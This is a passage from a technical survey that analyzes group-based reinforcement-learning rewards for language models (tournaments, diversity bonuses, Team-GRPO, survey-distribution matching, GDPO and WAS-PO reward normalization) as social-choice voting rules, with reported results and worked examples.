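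In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid a shared reference by splitting the group into random pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and they discard the pair from training if the verdicts conflict. Each response still faces a random opponent from the current policy, but dropping inconsistent verdicts gives close contests less weight. The method also gives longer winners a smaller reward, which makes length an explicit part of the rule.

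### Tournaments as voting rules

Tournaments are a compromise between comparing each attempt with one opponent and comparing it with all the others. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five formats for training a travel-planning agent based on Qwen3-8B. Each format ranks a group of eight attempts, and the ranks become evenly spaced rewards that GRPO then normalizes. In the table, performance is the share of decided comparisons with a fixed baseline that the trained agent won, averaged over five kinds of task.

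| Format | Comparisons for $K$ responses | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each response with one anchor | $K-1$ | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | order of $K \log K$ | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | $2K-2$ | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | $2K-2$ | 32.5% |
| Round robin | $K(K-1)/2$ | 32.9% |

Before this training, the agent won 16.4%. A Swiss system pairs responses with similar records in each round, and double elimination removes a response after two losses. The seeded knockout first compares each response with an anchor, which is the response the policy produces when it always picks its most likely next token. It then uses the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds.

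Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as a round robin and takes about half the computation. But with 250 test prompts, each figure has an error of about three points from sampling alone, so the experiment can't rank the top three formats.

In the main comparison, ArenaRL had a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. The tournament may not explain the whole difference, because ArenaRL's judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while GRPO's judge read only the final answer.

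These formats are different voting rules. A round robin ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat, which is Copeland's rule applied to the judge's verdicts. The anchor format compares every response with a single anchor response, so changing the anchor can change the order, as changing the baseline did on AlpacaEval.

A knockout always picks the Condorcet winner if every match follows the majority, because the Condorcet winner never loses. With a cycle, the winner depends on the bracket. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and one of the three gets a bye, meaning it goes straight to the final. The response with the bye always wins, because the only response that could beat it loses the first match. For example, if A has the bye, B beats C and then loses to A.

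A group of four or eight needs no byes, but a weak response can have the same effect as a bye. If a fourth response, D, loses to A, B and C, whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the tournament. Seeding usually pairs the strongest seed with the weakest, so the seeding round, and therefore the anchor, determines which member of the cycle training reinforces.

Noisy matches are a problem even without a cycle. Suppose a randomly chosen rater decides each match in the 60/40 example, and A, B and C are equally likely to get the bye. B then wins 48% of tournaments, A 44% and C 8%. Repeating the tournament gives more precise estimates of these percentages but doesn't put A first. As with win rates, A benefits only when C becomes rare in the policy's samples.

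In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat the tournament with a new random bracket each time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, using groups of eight. In one format, the judge compares reports in pairs and the winner advances. In the other, the judge reads four reports at once and picks two to advance, until two are left. A report earns one point each time it advances, and its points from all the repeats become its GRPO reward.

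These formats also give the top places different rewards than a round robin does. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently and the tournament repeats many times, the GRPO advantages approach the following values.

| Place | Round robin | Knockout in pairs | Two advance from each four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
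| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

The pairs format concentrates the reward on first place. The format with groups of four can't distinguish the best report from the second best, since both always advance. ArenaRL avoids these differences by converting the final places to evenly spaced rewards, but the places still depend on the bracket.

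Yang and colleagues report that their best setting scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench after the second round of training, compared with 50.57 for full pairwise win rates. They describe this as a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but a baseline that normalizes each rubric criterion separately scored 50.71. The best setting was one of ten, each trained once, and the ten averaged 51.8, only about a point above the baselines. The number of repeats had no consistent effect. With the pairs format, three repeats gave the best score after the first round of training (52.28) and the worst after the second (47.81).

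The savings are easier to confirm. Three repeats of the pairs format take 21 comparisons per prompt, compared with 28 for all pairs, and the training run took 68 hours instead of 89. Separate scores were still much faster, at about 11 hours.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods with the same base model and judge. On travel planning, the model trained with Writing-Zero's single reference won 25.8% of comparisons with the baseline, compared with 32.2% for Pref-GRPO's full win rate and 35.9% for ArenaRL's seeded knockout. For eight groups of 16, the full win rate needed 960 judge calls and the knockout 240. The differences in performance don't isolate the effect of the tournament format, because only ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and only ArenaRL trained without preliminary supervised training.

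ArenaFlow itself won 55.4%. It uses the same seeded knockout, but the judge also identifies which steps helped the winner. Those steps get extra credit, with more for wins in later rounds. ArenaFlow also saves successful strategies for reuse. Removing the saved strategies lowered the result to 41.2%, while weighting all rounds equally lowered it only to 51.1%. Giving later rounds more weight makes sense if later opponents are stronger, but when the verdicts form a cycle, a response may reach the final only because of its place in the bracket.

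## Rewards for differing from the group or matching a population

Like a win rate, a diversity reward depends by design on the other responses in the group. Developers add diversity rewards because language models often give similar responses to the same prompt. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct responses and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on quality alone cut its number of distinct responses from 5.28 to 2.08.

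That paper's remedy, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) proposed GAPO, which lowers a response's reward when much of the group gave the same answer. Other methods aim to match a specified distribution of answers, such as survey results.

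Most of these methods pass the reward to GRPO unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean then changes what training maximizes.

### How the baseline changes the objective

Suppose a response's reward can depend on its groupmates but not on their order. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the expected reward of a response $y$, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total expected reward of its $K-1$ groupmates. Gao and colleagues call $\text{ext}(y)$ the externality.

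A natural goal is to maximize the group's average reward $J$. Making $y$ more likely changes both its own reward and its groupmates' rewards, so the true gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Under RLOO, which subtracts the groupmates' mean reward, the average advantage of $y$ is $\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\text{ext}(y)$, and under Dr. GRPO it is a fixed multiple of this. (Gao and colleagues call this version simply GRPO.) Plain REINFORCE uses a baseline unrelated to the group, such as the average reward on other prompts, so the externality drops out. Apart from step size, all of these updates have the form

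$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for the true gradient, 0 for REINFORCE and $-\frac{1}{K-1}$ for RLOO and Dr. GRPO.

With ordinary scores, a response has no effect on its groupmates' rewards. The externality is then a constant, which contributes nothing to the average update, so $\alpha$ doesn't matter. When rewards depend on the group, a negative $\alpha$ means that a response gains by lowering its groupmates' rewards. For example, if two responses are penalized for giving the same answer, the penalty lowers each one's reward but also lowers the baseline it is compared with, and in a group of two these effects cancel exactly.

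Anschel and colleagues argue that the standard estimator stays unbiased because the reward depends on the sampled responses but does not explicitly contain the model's parameters. That condition does guarantee that

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_i \sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(y_j)\Big]$$

But this formula multiplies each reward by the gradients of all $K$ responses, whereas GAPO multiplies it only by the gradient of the response that earned it. The terms GAPO omits are the externality, and subtracting the group mean reintroduces it with the wrong sign.

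### Diversity bonuses and win rates

Many group rewards add up what a response earns from each groupmate. Let $M(y,y')$ be what $y$ earns from $y'$. It splits into a symmetric part $S$, which both responses receive, and an antisymmetric part $A$, which one gains and the other loses:

$$S(y,y') = \frac{M(y,y') + M(y',y)}{2}, \qquad A(y,y') = \frac{M(y,y') - M(y',y)}{2}$$

Here $y$ earns $S + A$ and its groupmate earns $S - A$. Adding $\alpha$ times the groupmate's share to $y$'s own gives $(1+\alpha)S + (1-\alpha)A$.

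| Update | $\alpha$ | Weight on symmetric part | Weight on antisymmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 4 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | −1/7 | 6/7 | 8/7 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True gradient | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A bonus for differing is symmetric, since $y$ differs from $y'$ as much as $y'$ differs from $y$. Dr. GRPO therefore gives it no weight in groups of two, a third of its true weight in groups of four, and less than half in groups of any size. The original GRPO also gives it no weight in groups of two, where only the sign of the difference between the two rewards matters.

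Win rates, by contrast, always average one half within a group, so the reward is antisymmetric apart from a constant, and the true gradient is zero. Dr. GRPO still learns from win rates, and it weights them $\frac{K}{K-1}$ times as heavily as REINFORCE does. The extra weight changes only the step size if win rates are the only reward, but if a developer adds them to an ordinary score, they count for more than intended, and for twice as much as intended in groups of two.

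Gao and colleagues argue that no designer would want to reward a response for lowering the rewards of others in its group. This is convincing for diversity rewards, but not for win rates, which are meant to reward a response for beating the others. A policy updated along the true gradient of the group's total reward would learn nothing from win rates.

### Team-GRPO and when a larger bonus is enough

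Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, sets $\alpha$ to 1 by measuring what each response adds to its group:

$$A_i^{\text{Team}} = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G \setminus \{y_i\})$$

Here $R(G)$ is the group's total reward, and $R(G \setminus \{y_i\})$ is the total recomputed with $y_i$ removed. The recomputed total doesn't depend on $y_i$, so it reduces noise without changing the average update.

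Suppose three equally good responses give the answers X, X and Y, and each response's reward is the fraction of the other two that differ from it. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 2. A response's advantage is this total minus 1.5 times the total without that response. Removing one X leaves two different answers and a total of 2, so each X gets $2 - 1.5 \times 2 = -1$. Removing Y leaves two identical answers and a total of 0, so Y gets 2. These advantages are 6 times the Dr. GRPO advantages of −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Of that factor of 6, a factor of 1.5 also applies to quality scores and only changes the step size. The remaining factor of 4 gives the diversity bonus more weight relative to a quality score.

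For symmetric bonuses in groups of three or more, a developer can therefore get the same result by keeping Dr. GRPO and multiplying the bonus by $\frac{2(K-1)}{K-2}$. This factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight, but no factor works for groups of two.

DARLING-style rewards are harder to fix because a response's gain from differing also depends on its own quality. If the reward is $q_i(1 + \lambda D_i)$, where $q_i$ is quality, $D_i$ is the average distance to the groupmates and $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity, then the Dr. GRPO advantage in groups of two is

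$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda D_{12})$$

In a group of two, two different good answers get zero, as do two copies of the same good answer. Raising $\lambda$ only strengthens the ranking by quality. In larger groups, retuning $\lambda$ helps but does not exactly reproduce Team-GRPO's objective. In calculations on small sets of answers with graded distances, Dr. GRPO with the best $\lambda$ reached 11% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight.

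DARLING uses groups of eight and a classifier that labels each pair as the same or different. In the calculations closest to that design, Dr. GRPO reached 93% without retuning, so the flaw should have little effect on DARLING. DARLING's own results are consistent with this. Llama 3.1 8B trained with DARLING gave 5.49 distinct responses out of ten, up from 5.28 before training, and had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the quality-only GRPO model (55.2% against 48.7%).

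Larger groups don't always help, however. One reward multiplies correctness by the number of different solution strategies in the group. With this reward, Dr. GRPO reached 67% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of two but 44% in groups of eight.

When the reward comes from pairwise distances, Team-GRPO can reuse the distances already computed and needs no extra model calls. When a judge reads the whole group at once, Team-GRPO needs $K$ more judge calls per group. Its gradient estimates are also noisier than RLOO's. In one exact calculation, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high in groups of four or more, and 5.3 times as high in groups of three. In groups of two, removing a response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing total from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

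### From plurality to proportional output

Suppose 50% of survey respondents choose answer 1, 30% choose answer 2 and 20% choose answer 3, and a developer wants the model to reproduce these shares. With $t(y)$ as the target share of answer $y$, Gao and colleagues study the reward

$$r_i = 2t(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

The penalty for repeating a groupmate's answer has an expected value of $\pi(y_i)$. The group's average reward is therefore a constant minus the squared distance $\sum_y (\pi(y) - t(y))^2$, which is smallest when the policy matches the target. The penalty is symmetric, so an update with weight $\alpha$ pushes each answer according to $2t(y) - (1+\alpha)\pi(y)$. Training settles when this quantity is equal for all the answers still in use:

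$$\pi(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{2t(y) - c}{1+\alpha}\right)$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Dr. GRPO in groups of two, $1+\alpha = 0$ and the penalty vanishes, so all the probability goes to the most popular answer.

| Training | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
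| Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| REINFORCE | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Team-GRPO | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If each respondent's answer is a vote, these schemes are different voting rules. Dr. GRPO in groups of two applies plurality rule, so the option with the most first-choice votes wins outright. Team-GRPO gives each option a probability equal to its share of the votes. Social choice theory calls this random dictatorship, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes as drawing one individual at random and deploying that person's ideal. The other schemes lie in between. They drop options that fall below a threshold and multiply the gap in vote share between any two surviving options by $2/(1+\alpha)$, which is 3 for Dr. GRPO in groups of four and 2 for REINFORCE.

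All of these rules ignore second choices. In the 60/40 example, Team-GRPO would train the model to produce A 60% of the time and B 40%, and plurality would choose A, which is also the Condorcet winner. But plurality can pick a response that most raters rank last. If 40% of raters rank A > B > C, 35% rank B > C > A and 25% rank C > B > A, A wins under plurality even though 60% of raters prefer both B and C to A.

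When every permitted answer has the same target share, there are no gaps between shares to magnify, and Dr. GRPO reaches the target in any group larger than two. This may explain why GAPO worked. With groups of 32 and a uniform target, it reduced the divergence between Qwen2.5-7B's choices and the target from 0.31 to 0.09. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri et al., 2026) generalized GAPO's reward to arbitrary targets but tested it only with equal shares for all five categories or for three of the five. Neither set of experiments could reveal a bias that appears when the target shares are unequal.

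Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently found the same kind of bias in *Sample What You Say*. Their reward doubles the penalty for repetition, which makes the expected update correct as long as nothing is subtracted from the reward. They prove that subtracting the group mean adds a push toward fewer answers, with weight $1/K$. In groups of 64, the size they analyze, this shifts at most 1.6 percentage points of probability. In groups of two, their reward gives exactly the Dr. GRPO advantages above and ends in plurality.

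### Matching survey answers

To test these predictions, Gao and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys and the answers people gave in each country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) and found that a language model's answers were often far more concentrated than those of the people surveyed. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

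Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, using the reward above. They tested it on 510 questions it had not seen in training. The table gives the squared distance between the model's answers and the country's actual answers after 200 training steps. The untrained model's squared distance was 0.197. Every run used 256 responses per step, so larger groups meant fewer questions per step.

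| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | – | – |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, group mean subtracted | same as Dr. GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

REINFORCE has the same expected update at every group size, so Gao and colleagues ran it only once. With Dr. GRPO in groups of two, on 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help. The errors were 0.508 in groups of two and 0.207 in groups of four. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured probabilities of the most common answer correlated at 0.995, although the measured values averaged 0.05 lower.

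This is strong evidence for the theory, since Gao and colleagues made the predictions before running the experiments. It is weaker evidence that developers need Team-GRPO in particular. In groups of two, replacing the group baseline with an unrelated one produces most of the improvement, from 0.491 to 0.131. In groups of eight, doubling the repetition penalty, as Arabi and colleagues do, works as well as Team-GRPO.

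### Diversity in open-ended responses

The *NoveltyBench* experiment used a DARLING-style reward. The benchmark counts two responses as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. This is decided by a trained classifier that agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The benchmark's utility score sums the quality of the distinct responses, giving less weight to later ones on the assumption that a user asks for another response with probability 0.8.

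Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 other prompts with $\lambda = 2$, then sampled ten responses to each of 400 benchmark prompts. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Utility | Distinct responses | Quality of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
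| Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with Dr. GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. The formula for groups of two predicts that a larger diversity weight makes Dr. GRPO less diverse, and raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 did lower its number of distinct responses from 3.19 to 2.65.

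The reward model and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, so Gao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the responses to 100 prompts. Team-GRPO's lead in utility was 0.61 in groups of two and 0.26 in groups of eight, smaller than before but still statistically significant. A user who reads only one response would do better with Dr. GRPO, whose first response scored higher under both judges. Team-GRPO is better only if users ask repeatedly or if variety across users is valuable in itself.

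### Whether output should be proportional

The survey experiment treats the population's distribution of answers as the goal. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism, in which a model is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. This is the right goal for simulating survey respondents, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that a population's distribution of opinions is often a more useful target than a single representative answer.

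Matching a population is a poor goal for factual questions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that if 10% of people believed the Earth is flat, a proportional model would confidently assert this in about 10% of conversations. The *Roadmap* adds that proportional output repeats harmful opinions if they are common, requires someone to choose the population, and introduces randomness where developers may need tight control.

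Proportional output can also serve individual users worse on questions of taste. Suppose users have the same 50/30/20 split of opinions and each wants their own favourite answer. Always giving answer 1 satisfies 50% of them, whereas sampling in proportion satisfies only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$. However, sampling sometimes gives the other half the answer they want, which is more valuable when the same people ask many times. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) similarly notes that randomizing may be acceptable and even desirable when a small group votes repeatedly on where to meet.

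*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method with an adjustable trade-off between proportional output and choosing the Condorcet winner. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to random sampling: presenting several defensible views in one response, or answering from a perspective the user specifies. For advice on contested questions, either seems better than giving each user a randomly chosen person's opinion. Variety is useful for requests such as jokes or story ideas, but there is usually no reason to match a population's proportions.

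## Adding up several rewards or several raters

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length, or on scores from several reward models. Each reward then acts as a voter, as rubric criteria do, and the training algorithm has to combine the scores into one advantage. It can add the scores and then normalize the total, or normalize each reward first and then add, and these two methods are different voting rules.

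### Normalizing after or before adding

Standard GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so responses keep the order of their raw totals. This works like an election in which voters rate each candidate and the highest total wins. In such an election, a voter who spreads their ratings widely has more influence than one who uses a narrow range.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out this influence for large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first has little effect on training. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into readable Japanese, GRPO raised the readability score from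 0.67 to 0.90, but the translation-quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was in plain English rather than Japanese, and so contained no difficult Japanese words.

The alternative is to normalize each of the $m$ rewards within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \bar r^{(k)}}{s^{(k)}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the developer's weight for reward $k$, and $\bar r^{(k)}$ and $s^{(k)}$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. With equal weights and uncorrelated rewards, each reward has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{m}$. Ichihara and colleagues used this formula, and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made it better known as group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. GDPO also rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order within a group.

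Samuel Merrill III proposed the same rule for elections in 1988. His standard-score voting, as quoted on Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System*, converts each voter's ratings to standard scores and elects the candidate with the highest sum.

### What GDPO gains

Liu and colleagues argue that adding rewards before normalizing them discards information. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better response +1 however large its lead. With two yes-or-no rewards, GDPO gives it +1 if it earned one more reward than the other response and +2 if it earned two more. With equal weights, GDPO does not distinguish three responses whose first rewards are 1, 1, 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0, 1, although Liu and colleagues claim it does. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their normalized values cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

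Their first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs with GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Without division by the standard deviation, it never learned the format. The format reward may have had too little influence, because it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

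A second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a competition test.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
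| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and shortened more responses. The differences were smaller on the other four mathematics tests, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of them for the two larger models. With three rewards for programming, code from the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

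Other researchers have found less consistent gains. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of coding model on seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate differed from GRPO's by −0.01, −0.19, +0.12 and +1.60 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On science questions, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, measured differences of +3.5, +0.1 and −0.7 points for three models. *What Broke & Why* reports that none of four GDPO variants beat the existing method, and attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal.

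Hu and colleagues' own method keeps the raw total but divides it by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards, instead of by the total's standard deviation. This leaves the order within each group the same as under GRPO. The average pass rate still rose by 0.8 to 4.2 points, so better results with several rewards don't necessarily require a different voting rule.

### The price of equal influence

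Under GDPO, the order of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose one response scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, written (1, 0), and another scores (0, 1). They tie under both methods. Then a third response joins the group and scores (0, 5). The scores on the first reward are now 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.471. On the second they are 0, 1 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.160. A one-point lead normalizes to 2.12 on the first reward but only 0.46 on the second, so (1, 0) now ranks above (0, 1). Each cell below adds the two normalized scores.

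| Third response | Advantage of (1, 0) | Advantage of (0, 1) | Advantage of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | – |
| (0, 5) | 1.414 − 0.926 = 0.488 | −0.707 − 0.463 = −1.170 | −0.707 + 1.389 = 0.682 |
| (5, 0) | −0.463 − 0.707 = −1.170 | −0.926 + 1.414 = 0.488 | 1.389 − 0.707 = 0.682 |

Adding (5, 0) instead has the opposite effect. The raw totals are 1, 1 and 5 in both cases, so GRPO keeps the tie and gives the first two responses −0.707 each. If the policy writes both kinds of third response equally often, GDPO's two shifts cancel on average. Otherwise, training favours one of the tied responses because of the other responses the policy tends to write.

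In groups of two, GDPO with equal weights counts the rewards on which each response wins. It therefore reproduces the earlier cycle over accuracy, clarity and brevity, even though all three responses in that example have the same raw total.

In the 60/40 example, GDPO's ranking also depends on which responses are in the group. Suppose two reward models represent the two camps, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each scores the responses by its camp's Borda points. GRPO always ranks B above A, because the raw totals follow the Borda order. GDPO follows the majority and ranks A above B (0.2 to −0.2) when the group contains only A and B, but it follows Borda and ranks B above A (0.49 to 0.24) when the group also contains C.

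Philosophers have studied the same problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and can't compare the theories' scales. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalizing variances is the best way to give each theory equal influence. It recommends measuring the variance across all the choices the person might face, partly because normalizing within each choice can produce cyclic recommendations. GDPO normalizes within each group, which corresponds to the within-choice version the article advises against.

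Giving rewards equal influence can also conflict with what a developer wants. If eight of 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct answer, is too long, that answer's normalized scores are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, which total −2.87. A wrong answer of acceptable length gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74, so GDPO scores the wrong answer higher, even though the two answers' raw totals tie. The length penalty is large because violations are rare, which makes the standard deviation small.

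Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. In the example, the long correct answer would then get 0.12 and every wrong answer −1.88. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of its responses that exceeded the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* also recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

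### Correlated criteria as extra votes

Normalization gives each reward equal variance, but it doesn't correct for two rewards that measure the same thing. If a rubric scores politeness and courtesy separately and the scores always agree, that quality counts twice. If the rubric also has a third, unrelated criterion and weights all three equally, the final advantage has a correlation of 0.89 with politeness and 0.45 with the third criterion.

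In November 2026, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues proposed a correction called WAS-PO in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. The method estimates the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ of the rewards and multiplies the normalized rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This multiplication, called whitening, produces uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one of the original rewards. WAS-PO then applies the developer's weights to these components and adds them.

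Whitening removes only part of the double counting. As the correlation between two equally weighted rewards approaches 1, their combined weight falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, instead of to 1. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would reduce it to 1, an option that Olaleye and colleagues mention but don't pursue.

Unequal weights cause a worse problem. If two rewards have weights $a > b > 0$, whitening gives the second a negative weight when their correlation exceeds

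$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes the second quality. This happened on grade-school mathematics, where the second reward was for correct answers in the requested format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because a correct answer in the wrong format received the largest advantage.

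The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools. Training reward in the table is the weighted sum averaged over 500 steps, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Number of rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
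| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, but it was no more accurate on new prompts. The training gains may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also normalizes each reward across the whole batch instead of within the group. (In a large batch, that change alone would almost eliminate the reversals in the three-response example, since one extra response barely affects the batch's standard deviation.) Olaleye and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes only in runs with two rewards. They don't recommend the method for improving accuracy on new prompts, and they advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

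Correcting for correlation is also harder to justify for raters than for rubric items, because raters who always agree are still separate people, while rubric items that always agree may be redundant. Suppose 60 raters share one set of scores, 40 share another, and the two sets are uncorrelated. Whitening would give the two camps influence in proportion to $\sqrt{60}$ and $\sqrt{40}$, which turns a 60–40 majority into about 55–45.

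### Several agents that learn from each other

Separate models may each train on their own preference data while observing each other, with no central algorithm to add up the rewards. This can happen, for example, when institutions can't pool private data. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks which voting rule results.

In each round, each agent improves its responses by its own standard, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference is an average of the policies the agent observes, the agents influence each other's starting points and a collective rule emerges. This rule weights each agent by $h_v/\beta_v$, where $\beta_v$ is the strength of its penalty and $h_v$ is its share of the network's long-run attention. That share is high for agents observed by others who are themselves widely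 observed.

The agents' standard of quality determines what the weights apply to. If each agent $v$ uses a fixed reward $r_v$, all the agents move toward the response with the highest

$$\sum_v \frac{h_v}{\beta_v}\, r_v(y)$$

This rule depends on the size of the rewards. If the agents instead compare responses with the network's current behaviour, only their pairwise preferences matter. The policies may keep changing, but the collective policy, averaged over rounds, approximates a maximal lottery of the weighted preferences.

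Vojnović's example has three agents with equal penalties. The central agent divides 60% of its attention between the other two, and each of them gives the central agent 20%, so the long-run shares are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

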